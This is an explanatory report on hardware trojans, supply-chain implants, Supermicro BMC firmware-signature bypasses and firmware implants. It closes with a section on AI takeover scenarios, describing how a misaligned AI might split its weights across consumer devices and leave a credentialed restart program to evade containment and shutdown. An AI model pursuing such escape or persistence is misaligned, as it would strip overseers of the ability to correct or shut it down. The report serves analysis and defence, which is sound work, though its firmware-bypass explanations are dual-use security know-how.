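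With this change, any program can read encryption keys from protected memory or bypass the checks on startup software. It takes only two cells, compared with King's 1,341 gates. The team laid out the complete chips and checked them in simulation but never manufactured them, so nobody has photographed an altered Ibex. The researchers could infer how it would look from the 2023 images, which show the same cells.

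The backdoor has no trigger, so it is always on, an obvious weakness that the team acknowledges. The first ordinary program that tries something forbidden and succeeds will expose it. A test that checks whether the processor refuses forbidden requests should also expose it. Adding a trigger would take considerably more swaps, and the team did not show that it could build one entirely from lookalike cells. The 65-nanometre version is also easier to catch than the 28-nanometre one, because its library has no pair of cells with completely identical vias.

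"Indistinguishable" here means indistinguishable in this set of images, taken from the back of the chip. Imaging that shows dopants might separate some of the pairs, though it would be expensive for a whole chip, and the team did not test whether electrical measurements would reveal a swap. The team studied four libraries, only one of them at 28 nanometres. It expects inspection to be harder at smaller sizes, which is plausible because denser cells have more regular patterns, but today's server processors use much smaller sizes that nobody in this line of work has examined.

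Designers can defend against this particular attack by identifying the lookalike cells in advance and not using them. An attacker can still insert one, but it will no longer resemble the cell it replaces. Excluding nine types of cell from the 28-nanometre Ibex increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%, and changed its timing by 0.047%. Dorschel and colleagues also recommend protecting design files against tampering on their way to the factory, and ask factories to ensure that no two cells in a library share a via pattern. All of these measures have to be taken before manufacture, so they don't protect existing chips.

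### Why inspectors can check only samples

Milling and etching destroy the chip, so the inspector has to assume that the chips put into use are the same as the one examined. Dorschel and colleagues mention two ways to see inside a chip without damaging it, but detailed X-ray imaging needs a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, and infrared light gives too little detail.

Inspection is also slow. Puschner's team needed 23 to 53 hours of microscope time per chip, for areas of only one or two square millimetres. At the rate the team achieved on the 28-nanometre chip, a chip of 100 square millimetres would take about five months. Purpose-built microscopes would be faster, and several could be used in parallel, but checking every chip in a data centre this way would be impractical even if it left the chips intact.

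Inspecting a small sample can still be useful. Factories print circuits through masks, which work rather like stencils, and one set of masks produces a great many chips. If the attacker altered the masks, every chip made from them has the trojan, so dismantling a single chip could expose it. Implants on boards are harder to find by sampling because the attacker may have altered only one board in a thousand. Chips present the same problem if the attacker alters only some batches or swaps chips in transit. If one chip in a thousand is altered, inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including an altered one, as with boards. At 36 hours each, that would take over 12 years on one microscope.

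Electrical tests leave the chip intact, so a buyer could test every chip. The usual test compares a chip's power consumption with that of a chip known to be clean. Becker and colleagues report that this typically finds only trojans larger than about a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design. King's backdoor, at roughly one part in 1,300 of a small processor, would be near the limit. In a processor with a billion gates, the same 1,341 gates would be about one part in 750,000, far too small for this method to find. If every chip contains the trojan, there may also be no clean chip to compare against.

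Finally, an inspector needs the design files to compare the chip against. The company that designed the chip has them, but server buyers do not, and manufacturers rarely share them. Even the design company's comparison would miss a trojan like King's, because the malicious gates would be in the design files as well as in the chip.

### The Actel dispute

None of this shows that anyone has planted a trojan in a product on sale. The nearest public case is from 2012, when Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs said they had found a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a military-grade FPGA from the American company Actel, which Microsemi had since bought. They had extracted a secret key by precisely measuring the chip's power consumption, and the key unlocked undocumented functions on its test port. They said an attacker could use these functions to read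 the customer's confidential design, change security keys or permanently damage the chip, and that no software update could fix the problem.

The research contained no evidence that China was responsible, although early reports blamed it. Microsemi said that it could not confirm or deny the findings without more technical details, and that the chip had no feature designed to bypass a customer's security. It acknowledged an internal test facility, which it said was disabled in the devices it shipped. Robert Graham, a security researcher, thought the functions were most likely a debugging feature left in the chip, as designers often do.

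The dispute was mainly about intent. Skorobogatov and Woods produced good evidence that the functions were in the silicon and that a skilled person could unlock them. They did not show that anyone had added the functions to harm customers or changed the chip without Actel's knowledge. The distinction may matter little to customers, since an unfixable way in is dangerous whoever put it there. But an insecure test feature from the chip's own maker does not count as a hardware trojan unless someone shows that the maker intended it as a backdoor.

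Specialists disagree about whether hardware trojans have been found in practice. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2013, a year after the announcement, that there had been no such reports. The group behind A2 states on its project page, *Malicious Hardware*, that trojans "are found in commercial chips", and credits the University of Cambridge, presumably meaning this case. The more cautious view fits the evidence better. Investigators have not shown malicious changes to a commercial chip's circuitry in any other widely known case, so trojans have been demonstrated by researchers but not found in real use.

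The lack of a confirmed case is only weakly reassuring, because very few people dismantle commercial chips to look for trojans, and those who do would need the design file to recognise a well-chosen swap.

### Chips already in servers

The owner of a working server therefore has no practical way to show that its chips are free of trojans, and mostly has to trust the companies that designed and made them.

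Every trojan described here has to enter the chip before or during manufacture. An intruder who breaks into a server over the network can rewrite its firmware but cannot change the gates in its processor. The intruder can benefit from a trojan only if someone planted it earlier and the intruder knows how to use it.

The designs also differ in how much they would help an attacker whom the defenders have just removed. A2 and the Ibex backdoor give full control to a program that is already running, so after a clean reinstall the attacker would first need another way to run a program on the machine. Becker's weakened random numbers would make new encryption keys guessable, which might let the attacker read traffic or impersonate a user. Only King's processor offers a direct way back into a freshly installed machine, and the attacker must still get the packet to it. If the owner has disconnected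 the server from outside networks, the trojan would still be there, but the attacker would have no way to send it anything.

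## Documented cases of tampered hardware

Governments have tampered with hardware before it reached its buyers, and some of the evidence comes from their own records. The best-known examples are the NSA's interception of network equipment and Israel's sale of explosive pagers to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. Neither case involved spies slipping a part into an honest company's production line, which is what Bloomberg said Chinese operatives had done with Supermicro's boards.

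### NSA interdiction

NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article on signals intelligence (SIGINT) that a manager wrote for the agency's internal newsletter, describes how the agency intercepts servers, routers and similar devices on their way to a target, a practice called interdiction. The agency diverts the devices to a secret location, where staff of its hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, install "beacon implants", which later contact the NSA's covert network. The staff then repackage the devices and send them on to the buyer. The manager ranked these operations among the unit's most productive because they "pre-position access points into hard target networks".

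In one example the NSA manager gave, the agency intercepted equipment bound for the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, for use in its internet backbone. Several months later, a beacon in the equipment made contact, and the agency used it to explore the surrounding network. The NSA had not known that a mobile phone network also ran over that backbone. It was soon collecting call records that showed who was calling whom and from where, and it gained access to other mobile networks in the region.

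This is strong evidence of real use, because the agency was describing a success to its own staff. But the article doesn't give the number of devices or specify whether the beacon was an added part or altered firmware. Business Insider's *Photos Of The NSA's Secret Workshop Where It Intercepts Packages*, based on an Ars Technica account, describes the photographs as showing staff opening a Cisco router and installing beacon firmware. The NSA's caption mentions only a "load station" that implants a beacon. The Syrian case therefore shows that interdiction took place, but not that the NSA used a hardware implant.

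The public learned of the operation in May 2014 from the files of Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. No public evidence suggests that the Syrian company had found anything by then.

*Core Secrets*, an article on other leaked documents, suggests that undercover agents may carry out some of this work in the field. It quotes an NSA definition of supply-chain operations as "interdiction activities that focus on modifying equipment in a target's supply chain". This definition could include work inside a factory, but it refers to one target's equipment, not to everything the factory makes.

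### What the NSA's catalogue proves

In December 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel published 49 pages from a catalogue of the NSA's spying equipment. According to Crypto Museum, the pages are believed to have come from someone other than Edward Snowden, though people often call them Snowden documents. Most pages of the NSA's *ANT Product Data* (2008) include a status line that helps separate products in use from those still in development.

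| Product | Type | Status line |
|---|---|---|
| BULLDOZER, used with software called GINSU | Hardware implant in a desktop PC's expansion slot | "Released / Deployed" |
| IRONCHEF | Altered BIOS working with a hardware implant in an HP server | "Ready for Immediate Delivery" |
| FIREWALK | Hardware implant in a network socket | "Prototype Available" |
| COTTONMOUTH-I | Hardware implant in a USB plug | Available from January 2009, five months after the page's date |
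| DEITYBOUNCE | Firmware implant in Dell servers | "Released / Deployed" |
| JETPLOW | Firmware implant in Cisco firewalls | "Has been widely deployed" |

BULLDOZER is the best evidence here that the NSA used hardware implants against computers. NSA staff installed the device during interdiction. If the owner later removed the agency's spyware by reinstalling the operating system, GINSU could restore it at the next restart. IRONCHEF was meant to do something similar for servers, using a hidden two-way radio. If somebody removed the spyware, operators could get back into the machine, find out why the spyware was gone and reinstall it. Such persistence makes hardware implants worrying, though the page doesn't show that anyone had used IRONCHEF.

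Hudson's *Modchips of the State* lists another well-known product, GODSURGE, as a hardware implant for Dell servers. Strictly speaking, GODSURGE is software that runs on a small added device called FLUXBABBITT. The device attaches to the server's JTAG debugging connection, which gives direct access to the processor. GODSURGE can use this access to install spyware each time the server starts.

The status lines are good evidence because the NSA wrote them for its own staff, but they are very brief. "Released / Deployed" shows that BULLDOZER had left the laboratory, but not how many machines it went into, whose they were or how long it stayed hidden. Nobody had come forward with one of the hardware implants from a real system when LevelBlue's undated post on the catalogue, *Detecting A Surveillance State*, appeared. The post suggests that an owner could find BULLDOZER by opening the case and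 looking for an unfamiliar card. An implant like that stays hidden mainly because few owners look, and it is much cruder than a chip the size of a grain of rice.

The catalogue entry for FIREWALK is only an advertisement. The device would sit inside a network socket, copy and inject traffic, and communicate by radio, so a firewall would not stop it. The page text in Schneier on Security's *FIREWALK* lists 50 units at $537,000, or $10,740 each. COTTONMOUTH-I cost about twice as much, also in lots of 50. At those prices, the NSA was probably planning for dozens of targets rather than thousands of servers.

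FIREWALK makes one part of Bloomberg's reporting more plausible. Yossi Appleboum said his firm had found an implant in the network socket of a Supermicro server, and the NSA had evidently thought such a device worth building ten years earlier. However, Hudson notes that ordinary network sockets often contain small transformers, and that people have mistaken odd parts in them for implants.

### Pagers, radios and cipher machines

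On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to Hezbollah members exploded in Lebanon and Syria. Hand-held radios exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands. That November, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he had approved the pager operation.

Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had explosives built into the pagers from the start rather than intercepting another company's shipment. It sold them through front companies under the brand of the Taiwanese firm Gold Apollo. Hezbollah bought about 5,000 and used them for months. Reuters later reported that the explosive was a thin sheet between two battery cells, and that Hezbollah had put pagers through airport-style scanners without setting off an alarm. Nobody outside the operation is known to have exposed it before Israel detonated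 the pagers.

The radios are the closer parallel to the Supermicro claims. The Washington Post reported that Mossad began getting them into Lebanon in 2015 and used them to eavesdrop on Hezbollah for nine years. A former Mossad agent told *60 Minutes* that Hezbollah had bought more than 16,000. The explosions prove that someone had tampered with the radios, but the evidence of eavesdropping is what officials told reporters.

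These operations show that a state can tamper with thousands of devices before sale and hide the tampering from a very suspicious customer. They are weaker evidence that China could have done what Bloomberg described. Mossad controlled the seller, so it didn't have to get an unauthorised part past an honest manufacturer's engineers and tests. An explosive also needs to work only once, whereas a chip on a server board has to alter the firmware reliably without crashing the machine.

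Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, is an older case with much wider distribution. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970, so here too the spies owned the supplier. It sold equipment to more than 120 countries, many of which received machines with deliberately weakened encryption. The operation stayed secret until 2020, when journalists published details from the CIA's internal history. The weakness was part of the design, so factory workers only had to build the machines correctly, and an inspector comparing a machine with its plans would have found nothing wrong. The weakened encryption let the agencies read messages but did not give them control of anyone's computers.

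### Trackers in AI server shipments

In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of advanced AI chips to catch people sending them to China in breach of export controls. Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) attributes this to two people with direct knowledge, who said the authorities used trackers only on selected shipments under investigation.

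Five other people in the AI server business told Reuters that they knew of trackers in shipments from Dell and Supermicro. According to BusinessDay, which carried the report, the trackers were usually in the packaging, and these people didn't know who had installed them or where along the route. Crouse (2025) writes in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* that some were inside the servers. Reuters could not find out how often the authorities had used trackers on chip shipments or when they had started. It reported that resellers had removed some from servers.

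The US government has not officially confirmed hiding trackers in shipments, as The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* notes. Like Bloomberg's claims, this one relies on anonymous sources, but it is much easier to believe. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) points out that US law enforcement has used location trackers in this way for decades, and hiding one in a box requires no knowledge of the server's design.

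A tracker shows its owner where a shipment is but gives no access to the computer. Still, the report shows that someone could open a modern AI server in transit and add a part. An attacker with the same opportunity could in principle install something worse, but nothing in the report suggests that anyone did.

### Concealment, containment and cover

Hudson judges covert hardware operations by three tests. The implant should be concealed, so that the victim doesn't notice it, and contained, so that it reaches only the target. The operation should also have cover, so that anyone who finds the implant will struggle to work out who put it there.

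Interdiction does well on all three. The agents can choose the machine and hide the implant in a way that suits it, and only one customer receives that machine. If the customer finds the implant, suspicion could fall on the manufacturer, the shipping company, a customs officer or the customer's own staff. The NSA's role was eventually exposed, but through a leak of its records. The main disadvantage is that interdiction is hard to scale, because somebody has to intercept, open and reseal every package.

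Altering boards in a factory is better suited to large-scale tampering, but Hudson thinks it passes only the concealment test. It fails the containment test because of the targeting problem that FitzPatrick could not solve, and any customer who receives an altered board by accident might find the implant. Hudson also sees no good cover story for chips buried between a board's layers, since only someone who helped make the board could have put them there.

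The operation described in Bloomberg's 2018 article looks careless by these tests. Bloomberg reported that it spread to almost 30 companies, that investigators traced it to particular factories, and that Amazon and Apple found the hidden implants.

Defenders of the story can reasonably reply that containment is easier if the factory knows whose order it is filling, or if it alters only small batches like those in Bloomberg's 2021 article. Containment also matters less to an attacker who wants access to many organisations and can leave most of the chips idle. Subcontractors and middlemen give a government some distance from the tampering, and a fake part that replaces a genuine one could pass for ordinary cost-cutting by the factory.

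The last answer would fit Hudson's false resistor, but not the added chips that Bloomberg described. The other answers are plausible, but each makes the operation smaller or less active than the 2018 article claimed. China may also have accepted a high risk of discovery. Israel did not need to hide its tampering with the pagers indefinitely, because it always planned to detonate them, which would reveal the tampering. A spying operation usually has to stay secret to remain useful, so the pager case lends little support to Bloomberg's claims.

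Leaks exposed the NSA's interdiction and Crypto AG, and Israel exposed the pagers itself. No customer's inspection publicly revealed any of the three operations. A hidden implant can evidently go unreported for years, so the lack of a known case is weaker evidence than it first appears. This helps the defender less with the Supermicro story, because Bloomberg said that customers and investigators did find the chips.

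No confirmed case here combines covert access to computers, insertion at the factory and wide distribution. The NSA gained covert access through interdiction, but it altered equipment in transit and only for chosen targets. The pagers and radios had explosives in them before they were sold, but they went to one customer. Crypto AG's weakened machines come closest because they reached many countries, but they exposed messages rather than computers. If Bloomberg's account of the boards is true, it would be the first publicly known operation to combine all three.

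| Case | Method | Scale | What the attacker gained | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and the Syrian telecom company | Implant added in transit; hardware or firmware unclear | One customer; number of devices unknown | Covert network access | Found in real use, from the NSA's own records |
| NSA's BULLDOZER | Hardware implant added in transit | Unknown | Spyware that could survive a reinstall | Found in real use, but only from a status line |
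| NSA's FIREWALK | Hardware implant in a network socket | Prototype, priced in lots of 50 | Ability to copy and inject network traffic | Demonstrated by the NSA; no evidence of use |
| Hezbollah's pagers | Explosives built in; sold through front companies | About 5,000, to one customer | Remote detonation | Found in real use |
| Hezbollah's radios | Explosives built in before sale | Reportedly over 16,000, to one customer | Remote detonation; reportedly eavesdropping | Explosives found in real use; eavesdropping alleged |
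| Crypto AG | Weakened design from a company that spies owned | Many of its 120 or more customer countries | Readable messages | Found in real use, from the CIA's own history |
| Trackers in AI servers | Tracker added to packaging, sometimes to the server | Selected shipments; number unknown | Location only | Alleged, by sources with direct knowledge |
| Supermicro boards | Chip added at subcontractors' factories | Almost 30 companies (2018 article); small batches (2021 article) | Remote control of servers | Alleged |

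## Whether an attacker would choose hardware when firmware will do

Malicious firmware can give an attacker most of what a hidden chip would, without the need to bribe a factory or intercept a parcel. Many specialists doubted Bloomberg's story for this reason, even when they accepted that such a chip could work. FitzPatrick and Schneier on Security both made this argument in 2018.

An attacker who has written a firmware implant can copy it to a thousand servers for little more than the cost of copying it to one. The attacker can often install it from another country and delete it when the job is done. With a chip, somebody has to make it, get it onto the right board and leave it there for the owner to find. On this view an attacker would choose a chip only for something that firmware can't provide. Believers usually answer that a chip stays in place when the owner updates the firmware. (One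 of Schneier's readers replied instead that dictatorships don't do things the easy way, but that would explain any method equally well.)

### How Supermicro's update check approved altered firmware

Much of the best evidence on how easy firmware attacks are comes from Supermicro's own BMCs. In January 2025 the company released fixes for three flaws that NVIDIA's security researchers had found. One of them, CVE-2024-10237, let an attacker install altered firmware despite the BMC's check of the manufacturer's digital signature.

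Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, explains how the check worked. An administrator uploads a file, called an image, that contains the new firmware, the manufacturer's signature and a table listing the regions of the firmware. The BMC joins the regions that the table marks as signed and calculates their hash, or fingerprint. It then uses a key from its current firmware to test whether the signature fits. It accepts the image if

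the signature is valid for hash(R₁ ‖ R₂ ‖ … ‖ Rₖ)

where R₁ to Rₖ are the signed regions in the table and ‖ means that the BMC joins them end to end.

The cryptography is sound, but the table is part of the image that the BMC is checking, so an attacker can choose what gets hashed. The attacker can move the genuine code to unused space in the image, change the table to point there, and put malicious code where the BMC will look when it starts. The hash still covers the genuine code, so the signature is still valid, and the BMC installs and runs the malicious code.

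Supermicro needed three rounds of fixes. Ivanov and his colleagues at Binarly, a firmware-security company, got past the first two.

| Made public | Flaw | How an altered image got through |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2024-10237 | The BMC trusted the table in the uploaded image |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937 | The first fix limited what the table could contain, but the BMC still accepted a false table in place of the genuine one |
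| September 2025 | CVE-2025-6198 | Other Supermicro boards, including one with a hardware root of trust, had a similar flaw |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12006 | Binarly bypassed the fix for CVE-2025-7937 |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12007 | Binarly bypassed the fix for CVE-2025-6198 |

CVE-2025-6198 matters most for persistence, because a hardware root of trust should stop altered firmware from running even if it reaches the flash chip. At power-on, hardware that attackers can't rewrite checks the first piece of firmware, which checks the next, and so on. On the X13SEM-F board that Ivanov examined, this chain covered the BMC's bootloader, the small program that starts first, but not its kernel, the core of its operating system. The researchers altered the kernel, got it through the update check and confirmed that it ran on a real board. The same gap would presumably help a hardware implant,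 since the BMC would not check a kernel altered on its way from the flash chip either.

Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, found that one of the September patches had removed the checks added in January. He judged that the third round of fixes, released in January 2026, works and also stops an attacker from restoring an older, flawed version. But he was concerned that Supermicro had not changed its signing keys, and that on the X13SEM-F it ran the new checks in the BMC's ordinary operating system rather than in the protected environment used for the old ones. An intruder with full control of the BMC, the kind an owner most needs to remove, could potentially bypass them.

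### The access an attacker needs first

These attacks require administrative access to the BMC. Supermicro rates the two flaws from January 2026 at 7.2 out of 10 for severity, with "high" privileges required, and lists more than 100 affected board models. An attacker could also trick an administrator into installing the altered image, as Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* describes.

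An intruder who controls the server's operating system may already be close to administrative access to its BMC. According to Moore, BMCs that run OpenBMC, a widely used open-source firmware, accept commands from the server over an internal channel without a password and treat the sender as an administrator. HP's iLO 4 has a similar automatic login. Ivanov's posts include no test of this route on Supermicro's boards, but because such routes exist, needing BMC access may not delay an intruder for long.

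No public record shows anyone using these Supermicro flaws in a real attack. SecurityWeek's *Patch Bypassed for Supermicro Vulnerability Allowing BMC Hack* reported no evidence of exploitation for the September flaws, and Supermicro's later bulletin on the January flaws reports no known malicious use. The official record for CVE-2025-12006, MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026), includes a CISA assessment that lists exploitation as "none", but CISA made it on 17 January 2026, the day Supermicro announced the flaw. Few owners have tools that read BMC firmware, so Supermicro might not hear of an attack. The flaws count as demonstrated by researchers, and the demonstration is strong because Binarly ran its altered firmware on real boards and published working examples.

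Supermicro has since disclosed another BMC flaw, reported by the security team at CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI. Exploiting it also requires administrator privileges, and could let an attacker permanently compromise the controller. Supermicro again knew of no malicious use.

### The runZero survey

Other manufacturers' BMCs have flaws too. In August 2026 Moore, who runs the network-security company runZero, presented a survey of BMCs from many manufacturers. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported more than a dozen new flaws in products from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others, and about 86,000 BMCs reachable from the internet. Moore's slides give a figure of 83,659, which excludes decoys; these made up more than a fifth of the machines that answered. The slides also list 123 confirmed findings, many of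 them minor. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* (2026) names eight affected product families but withholds the technical details until the disclosure process with manufacturers ends.

Most of the flaws require a valid login, but Moore also found four ways to become an administrator without one, on three manufacturers' firmware. Before this work, an attacker with no password could have broken into about 2% of the internet-facing devices in the survey, using flaws that were already public. The new findings raised this share to 23%. In a sample from inside corporate networks, it rose from 8% to 29%. The corporate figure is more relevant to well-run data centres, which do not connect their BMCs to the internet but may still have an intruder on the internal network.

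Breaking into a BMC is easier than keeping access to it. Moore says it is "tough" to go from controlling a BMC's operating system to altering its firmware, and tougher still to reach the main server from there. On one manufacturer's BMCs, though, he found a way to keep access without altering the firmware. He restored an unsigned backup of the BMC's settings that contained a file the BMC would run at startup. A reset did not clear it, and the method worked on about four generations of the product.

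Moore's work also gives some idea of how much preparation a firmware attack takes. His team collected 282 firmware versions from 40 manufacturers and used AI models for much of the analysis and testing. In one month the models processed 38 billion tokens, the fragments of text they read and write. That is a large project for a private company but a small one for a spy agency, and the results apply to every server that runs the same firmware.

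### Firmware implants found in real use

Attackers have been using flaws in BMCs for years. On 25 June 2025 CISA (2025) added CVE-2024-54085 to its catalogue of exploited flaws. The flaw lets an attacker bypass the login of MegaRAC, a BMC firmware made by AMI. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* confirms that this was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, though iLOBleed had already exploited an older one. A listing shows only that attackers used a flaw, not that they left an implant behind.

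Amnpardaz announced iLOBleed in December 2021. The implant survived reinstalls, so its operators could wipe a server's disks again after it was rebuilt. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* notes that an administrator might have recognised it because the fake upgrade displayed a new version number on a login page that still had the old design. Amnpardaz thought that using such an expensive tool to destroy data was "a blatant mistake", because it made discovery more likely. An operator who didn't wipe disks might have kept the implant hidden for much longer.

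Neither Eclypsium nor Amnpardaz's employee on the HPE forum describes how anyone cleaned an infected server. Since the malware faked firmware upgrades, an owner would probably have had to rewrite the flash chip directly or replace the board.

LoJax, the main-firmware implant, became public in September 2018, days before "The Big Hack". It too survived reinstalls of the operating system. The Hacker News (2018) described removing it by rewriting the flash chip as a delicate manual job that required a clean image for that specific motherboard.

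The NSA's leaked catalogue lists two more firmware implants that the agency marked as deployed, one for Dell servers and one for Cisco firewalls. Sceptics who say that attackers have easier options can therefore point to several that attackers have used.

### What it is worth to survive an update

A hardware implant stays on the board when the owner updates the firmware, but malicious firmware can survive updates too, as iLOBleed did by faking them. The implant has a clear advantage only if the owner does something more drastic, such as rewriting the flash chip with an external programmer or replacing it.

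A hardware implant helps an attacker keep access longer than a firmware implant only if the owner takes a step that would remove the firmware implant but leave the hardware working, such as rewriting the flash chip directly. The chance of such a step is the most that hardware can add to the attacker's chance of keeping access. If owners took one on one compromised server in twenty, hardware would add at most five percentage points, and the attacker would have to run a factory operation and leave physical evidence. The chance is probably small for most companies but could be large for an agency that routinely replaces its flash chips, so hardware makes the most sense against the most careful targets.

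Updates can also stop a hardware implant from working, a possibility Hudson allowed for with his device. Supermicro's January 2026 fix, for example, moved the BMC's kernel to a different position in the X12STW-F board's firmware. A chip built to alter the kernel at its old position would now alter something else or do nothing. An attacker could design a chip that recognises the code wherever it appears, but it would have to be more complicated, and once the board had shipped it would be much harder to revise than a firmware implant.

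However, a hardware implant has advantages besides persistence. Someone who reads the flash chip will not find it. It can also give the attacker a way into a network they have not yet breached, whereas Binarly's attacks start from a BMC the attacker already controls. An implant with its own radio, like some in the NSA's catalogue, could even let the attacker reach a machine with no outside connection.

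These advantages help explain why the NSA deployed BULLDOZER, a hardware implant for desktop PCs, when it also had firmware implants. The brief catalogue entry for BULLDOZER does not give the agency's reasons, but the example refutes the claim that hardware is pointless whenever firmware would work.

The case for choosing hardware is weaker in Bloomberg's version, because anyone who can get a chip onto a board in the factory can usually load altered firmware there too. This also compromises the server before delivery, without an extra part, a change to the board's design or a conspiracy among the people who assemble it. Supermicro's BMCs had no signature check at the time, as Wood noted, so attackers could have loaded altered firmware without a flaw like the ones Binarly found. A buyer might compare the firmware with a clean copy or overwrite it on delivery, but the attackers would have had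 a good reason to prefer chips only if they expected their targets to do this. Few buyers could have read BMC firmware in 2014, eight years before Amnpardaz released its tool for HP's servers.

### Firmware, board and silicon compared

The table compares the firmware implant with a chip added to the board and a trojan inside a chip. Entries marked "estimate" are judgements based on the known cases and demonstrations, not published figures.

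| | Firmware implant | Hardware implant on the board | Hardware trojan in a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Control of the server or its BMC, often from a distance; or access to the factory or update site | The board itself, in transit or at the factory | The chip's design files or the factory that makes it |
| Preparation time | Weeks to months (estimate) | Months (estimate) | A year or more before the chip is in use (estimate) |
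| Cost per target | Close to nothing after the first (estimate) | About $2 for Elkins's chip; $10,740 for the NSA's FIREWALK; labour is extra | Very little per chip, after a possibly large initial cost (estimate) |
| What removes it | Rewriting the flash chip directly; an ordinary update may fail | A clean replacement board | A replacement that does not use the same compromised chip |
| Chance of attribution | Low to moderate: ESET linked LoJax to Sednit, but nobody has publicly identified iLOBleed's authors | Low if added in transit, higher if added at a factory (estimate) | Low, because it may pass for a design error (estimate) |
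| Grade of evidence | Found in real use | Found in real use in desktop PCs, from one NSA status line; demonstrated on servers; factory insertion alleged | Demonstrated by researchers |

The cost figures for board implants are not directly comparable. Elkins paid $2 for a part that he soldered on himself, while the NSA's price covered a finished device with a radio. Neither figure includes the cost of intercepting a shipment or corrupting a factory, which is probably the largest expense. The initial cost of a trojan could vary enormously. The cell swaps that Dorschel's team designed might need only one disloyal employee with the design files, whereas King's hidden processor mode would require access to the source code and substantial engineering.

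Attribution is also less clear-cut than the table makes it look. A factory implant leaves a part that investigators can trace. But Clive Robinson's idea of a chip that infects neighbouring servers with ordinary malware would help hide the chip's role, especially if it stayed idle through the first weeks of testing. Anyone who found the malware would probably assume it had come in over the network. This is fairly plausible, though nobody is known to have done it, and the attacker would still depend on the owner never examining that board.

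### What this implies for Bloomberg's claim

The comparison makes the 2018 story less likely but doesn't rule it out, because spy agencies don't always choose the easiest method. China also had better access to Supermicro's factories than most attackers could get. That access would have made planting chips easier for China than for anyone else, but it would have made altering firmware easier too.

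Bloomberg's 2021 article makes the choice of chips harder to explain. If its account of the Pentagon servers is true, and Beijing did not realise in 2013 that the Americans had found the BIOS code, China's spies had a working firmware implant in Supermicro's products and no obvious reason to think it had failed. Yet by Bloomberg's account, they were adding chips a year later. They may have wanted a backup, or a way into customers that the BIOS code could not reach, but Bloomberg did not report a motive, so a defender of the story has to supply one.

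The argument is strongest against the version of the story with almost 30 victims, in which attackers would have spread physical evidence widely to get what they could have got through firmware. It is much weaker against a version in which they altered only a few boards, meant for customers who inspect their firmware.

A second-hand account of a tampered server is weak evidence of an added chip unless the witness can describe the part. Suppose that firmware implants are twenty times as common as added chips, and that officials describe both as "compromised Supermicro boards". About 95% of such descriptions would then refer to firmware (20/21 ≈ 0.95). The true ratio is unknown, but the confirmed cases suggest that firmware implants are far more common.

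### What it implies for hardware persistence

Better defences could change the attacker's choice. If BMCs reliably checked all their firmware at every start, most firmware implants would stop working. So would most chips that alter firmware on its way to the BMC, unless the manufacturer had implemented the check badly. The attacker could still try options such as a trojan in the chip that performs the check, but that is the hardest to arrange and the least likely to be within an intruder's reach. Supermicro's year of failed fixes suggests that many servers are still far from having reliable checks.

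For now, if an intruder survives a clean reinstall, the server's owner should suspect the firmware first. iLOBleed's victims saw access return after a reinstall, and even after a BMC update that appeared to succeed, so its return is not evidence of an added chip. The owner would have reason to suspect hardware only if access came back after someone had rewritten every flash chip directly, and would still have to rule out a stolen password or another infected machine on the network first.

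## What AI takeover scenarios assume about surviving in hardware

A takeover scenario describes how a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions, could seize computing resources, networks or infrastructure and keep humans from recovering them. Hardware implants would help such an AI, but well-known scenarios and response plans contain little about implants or even firmware. Where they cover how the AI survives, it usually does so through copies of itself on many machines.

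### Copies that outlast a shutdown

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, gives an unusually detailed account of how an AI might survive a shutdown. He divides the response into two steps. Containment cuts the AI off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and power. Neutralisation then removes the AI itself. If people restore the networks before neutralisation is complete, they undo the containment.

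In Gruetzemacher's example, the AI prepares for containment by splitting up its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and saving the pieces on ordinary consumer devices. It also leaves behind a small program with the credentials to reach those devices. The program monitors the news, and when humans seem to be relaxing the containment, it restarts the AI across the devices with a prompt the AI wrote in advance. Gruetzemacher concedes that the AI might run extremely slowly in this form, and that collecting so many credentials would take long planning and great skill at hacking or persuasion.

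None of this needs an implant. The pieces could be ordinary files, which wiping the devices would destroy, but the defenders don't know which devices to wipe.

Gruetzemacher adds that replacing the network and computing infrastructure would give "nearly complete confidence" that the threat was gone, but he doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to existential. Replacing the machines would also remove any files hidden on their disks, so his remark does not necessarily mean that the AI could hide in hardware. If the AI had corrupted chip designs or factories, the new machines might have the same fault, and replacement would not justify that much confidence. In explaining how the AI survives, he relies on copies and does not mention firmware or implants.

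Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, considers an AI that has already spread around the world. He examines three drastic responses:

- **Nuclear explosions in space**, whose electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. Ordinary buildings would shield many machines, and the AI might restore itself from backed-up systems.
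- **Shutting down the internet**, which would hinder or contain the AI but not eradicate it.
- **Specialised AI programs**, which would either compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down and delete it.

Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, even without considering firmware or implants, because the AI's wide distribution is enough to defeat the defenders. If the AI did have implants, his hunting programs would be even less likely to work, since a program that runs in the operating system cannot remove malicious code from beneath it.

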